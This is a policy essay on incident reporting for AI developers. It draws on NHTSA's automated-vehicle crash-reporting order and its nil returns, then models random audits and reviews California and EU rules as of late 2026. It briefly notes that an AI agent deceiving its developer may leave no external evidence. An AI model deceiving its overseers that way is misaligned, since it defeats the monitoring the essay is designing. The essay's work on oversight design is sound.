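For four years, the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, required companies to tell it when they had nothing to report. *Standing General Order 2021-01* (2021) required 108 carmakers, suppliers and operators of automated vehicles to report the most serious crashes within a day of learning about them, and other crashes of self-driving vehicles on the 15th of the following month. A company with no monthly report or update due still had to file a nil return on the 15th "confirming the lack of any reportable information". Companies faced penalties of up to $22,992 per violation per day if they didn't respond, or didn't respond truthfully.

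The order also defined "notice" of a crash to include information from any source, such as a news story or a customer's complaint, whether or not the company had verified it. Under an AI law with the same definition, the time allowed for reporting would probably start when monitoring software raised a flag, not when a lawyer finished reviewing it. But a developer might respond by making its software less sensitive.

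The third amendment, in force since June 16, 2025, made a month without reports weaker evidence that no crashes happened. It ended the nil return, so companies now file only when they have a crash to report, and a month with a forgotten report looks the same as a month without crashes. It also extended the one-day deadline to five days and exempted crashes in which another vehicle hit the self-driving one and the damage was $1,000 or less.

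NHTSA's *Supporting Statements Part A* (2026) explains that the agency wanted to reduce paperwork and focus on the kinds of reports that had most informed its safety reviews. It estimates that dropping several categories of filing, including the nil returns, saved 5,639 hours a year. Even if nil returns accounted for all of that, the saving would be about an hour a week for each of roughly 100 companies.

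In *Comments of the American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators* (2026), the state officials' group lists the end of the "null monthly reports" among changes with "minimal safety cost", though it defers to NHTSA on how useful the reports are. The group was more worried about the exemption for minor crashes, because a self-driving car that fails to avoid another vehicle may have a defect even if the damage is slight.

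#### Do nil returns become boilerplate?

A developer that submits the same nil return every month may stop checking whether it is true. In the extreme case, every developer signs the form regardless of what happened, and the regulator learns no more from a nil return than it did from silence.

In the earlier example of 1,000 developers, 228 had an incident and filed nothing, but only 18 of those knew that they had to report it. If half of those 18 reported the incident rather than sign a false statement, the regulator's estimate of the chance that a silent developer had an incident would fall only from about 25% to 24%. The other 210 could sign in good faith, because they either hadn't found their incident or had decided that it didn't count.

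Ford's experience shows how a company could honestly report no incidents and be wrong. Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* describes two fatal crashes involving Ford's driver-assistance system, BlueCruise. Ford learned of one from a social media post two weeks later, and of the other when federal investigators called after a month. Ford had a program that collected data from its cars to evaluate the system, but hadn't designed it to transmit crash data. If a nil return had been due before Ford learned of the crashes, it could have signed one honestly.

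The objection is therefore right about a form with a single box to tick. A more demanding form would require developers to report facts that change every quarter: the number of runs, the share reviewed, the unread alerts, and the entries in the log of borderline events. If those questions also led developers to recognize half of the reportable incidents they would have misjudged, the estimate in the example would fall to about 20%. The figures would be useful even if no incident took place. For example, if a developer had 300 alerts last quarter and none this quarter, despite more runs, its monitor is probably broken.

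Consumer Reports goes further, recommending that manufacturers should have a duty to identify and report incidents if they have the technical ability to receive data from their vehicles or monitor their performance. Under a similar duty, AI developers that keep logs would have little excuse for not knowing about incidents, but regulators would also need to require developers to keep logs.

The case for nil returns is also stronger for AI than it was for cars. NHTSA could have received almost 1,300 of them a year. Ten frontier developers filing quarterly would produce 40, few enough for one official to read closely and follow up. Car crashes tend to leave evidence outside the company, such as police reports and injured people, whereas an AI agent that deceives its developer may leave none.

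Nil returns can't replace enforcement. Consumer Reports complained in *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program* that the 2025 order didn't meaningfully address underreporting. Two months after the order took effect, NHTSA opened an investigation into compliance with its reporting requirements (*Compliance with Standing General Order 2021-01 Reporting Requirements*, 2025).

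### Questions after a rival's report

When one developer reports an incident with a possible common cause, the regulator should ask the others about it directly. After the Irregular disclosures, it would have been useful to ask them whether they had used this testing company since January, whether they had searched the records of those tests, and what they had found.

In the earlier example, the first answer alone would have moved the 27% estimate for Google to either 3% or 67%.

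If only one developer has filed a confidential report, the regulator could reveal who filed by asking about that developer's supplier. It can reduce this risk by asking every developer about several suppliers at once.

A developer can also refuse to answer, so it matters whether the regulator can compel an answer. American road safety law lets NHTSA use a general or special order to require answers to specific questions. The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission request documents and information from providers of general-purpose models, and fine them for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. SB 53 gives California's Office of Emergency Services no comparable power over a developer that has filed nothing.

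### Random audits

If a regulator audits a random 20% of quarters with no incident reports, and an audit finds a hidden incident 80% of the time when there is one, the chance of exposing a given hidden incident is 0.2 × 0.8, or 16%.

The chance that an audit exposes any single hidden incident is low, but the chance of exposing at least one rises if a developer keeps hiding them. If it hides one incident in each of eight quarters, that chance is about 75%.

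Audits also add to the other ways an incident might come out. If the chance of exposure was already 20%, the audits raise it to about 33%. A $5 million filing then becomes worthwhile at losses of about $14 million instead of $24 million.

A regulator learns far more about a quarter from an audit than from silence. In the running example, a silent quarter has a 25% chance of hiding an incident, and an audit that finds nothing lowers that to about 6%. Over several years, the audits would also give AI regulators the independent count of incidents they lack. That count would grow slowly, because the regulator would audit only eight of the 40 silent quarters each year and, if 25% of silent quarters hid an incident, would find one or two.

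Random selection matters because a developer that knows which quarter the auditors will examine can prepare for it. The 80% detection rate is optimistic if the developer decides which logs to keep. If audits catch only 30% of hidden incidents, the chance of exposure drops from 16% to 6%, so a rule on keeping records may help more than additional audits.

### What is binding so far

California has moved quickly since the summer but has changed few of developers' obligations. On September 18, 2026, Governor Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new AI safety plans, reviving parts of a bill he had vetoed two years earlier (LAist, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026). The order asked for recommendations on mandatory independent verification, auditors embedded in companies and wider incident reporting (Moses, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*,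 2026).

The recommendations came out in November. The Governor of California wants the state to set baseline standards, require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, and expand incident reporting. A longer list of reportable events would mainly improve the judging step, and mandatory outside testing could improve the finding step.

The state has already enacted two laws about auditors, but Moses points out that neither requires a developer to hire one. SB 813 creates a voluntary system of state-approved verification organizations. An audit under it may count in a developer's favor in court, but it does not settle the case. AB 1405 requires AI auditors to register and meet independence standards.

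| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Does it bind developers? |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53's incident reports and whistleblower protections | In force | Yes |
| Illinois audits | First audits due in 2028 | Yes, for large developers |
| SB 813's verification organizations | Criteria for approving them due by May 1, 2027 | No, audits are voluntary |
| AB 1405's register of auditors | Starts in 2029 | No, it binds auditors |
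| California's November recommendations | Proposals | No |
| European Commission's requests for information | In force, with fines since August 2026 | Yes |
| Audit commitments in the White House framework | Voluntary | No |

A company that breaks a voluntary commitment may still face consequences, because the FTC can treat a false public promise as a deceptive practice. But nobody can fine it just for skipping an audit.

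Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). But Moses notes that California bills ordinarily take effect the following January unless they have an urgency clause, which needs a two-thirds vote, so a bill passed in 2027 might change nothing until 2028. The US Justice Department also has a task force that targets state AI laws.

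In the meantime, the Office of Emergency Services could publish guidance and invite developers to send voluntary nil returns, which state that they have no incidents to report, with details of their monitoring. A developer with thorough monitoring and a clean record would have a reason to accept, because it could finally show some evidence of both. The regulator could then ask developers that declined why they had done so.
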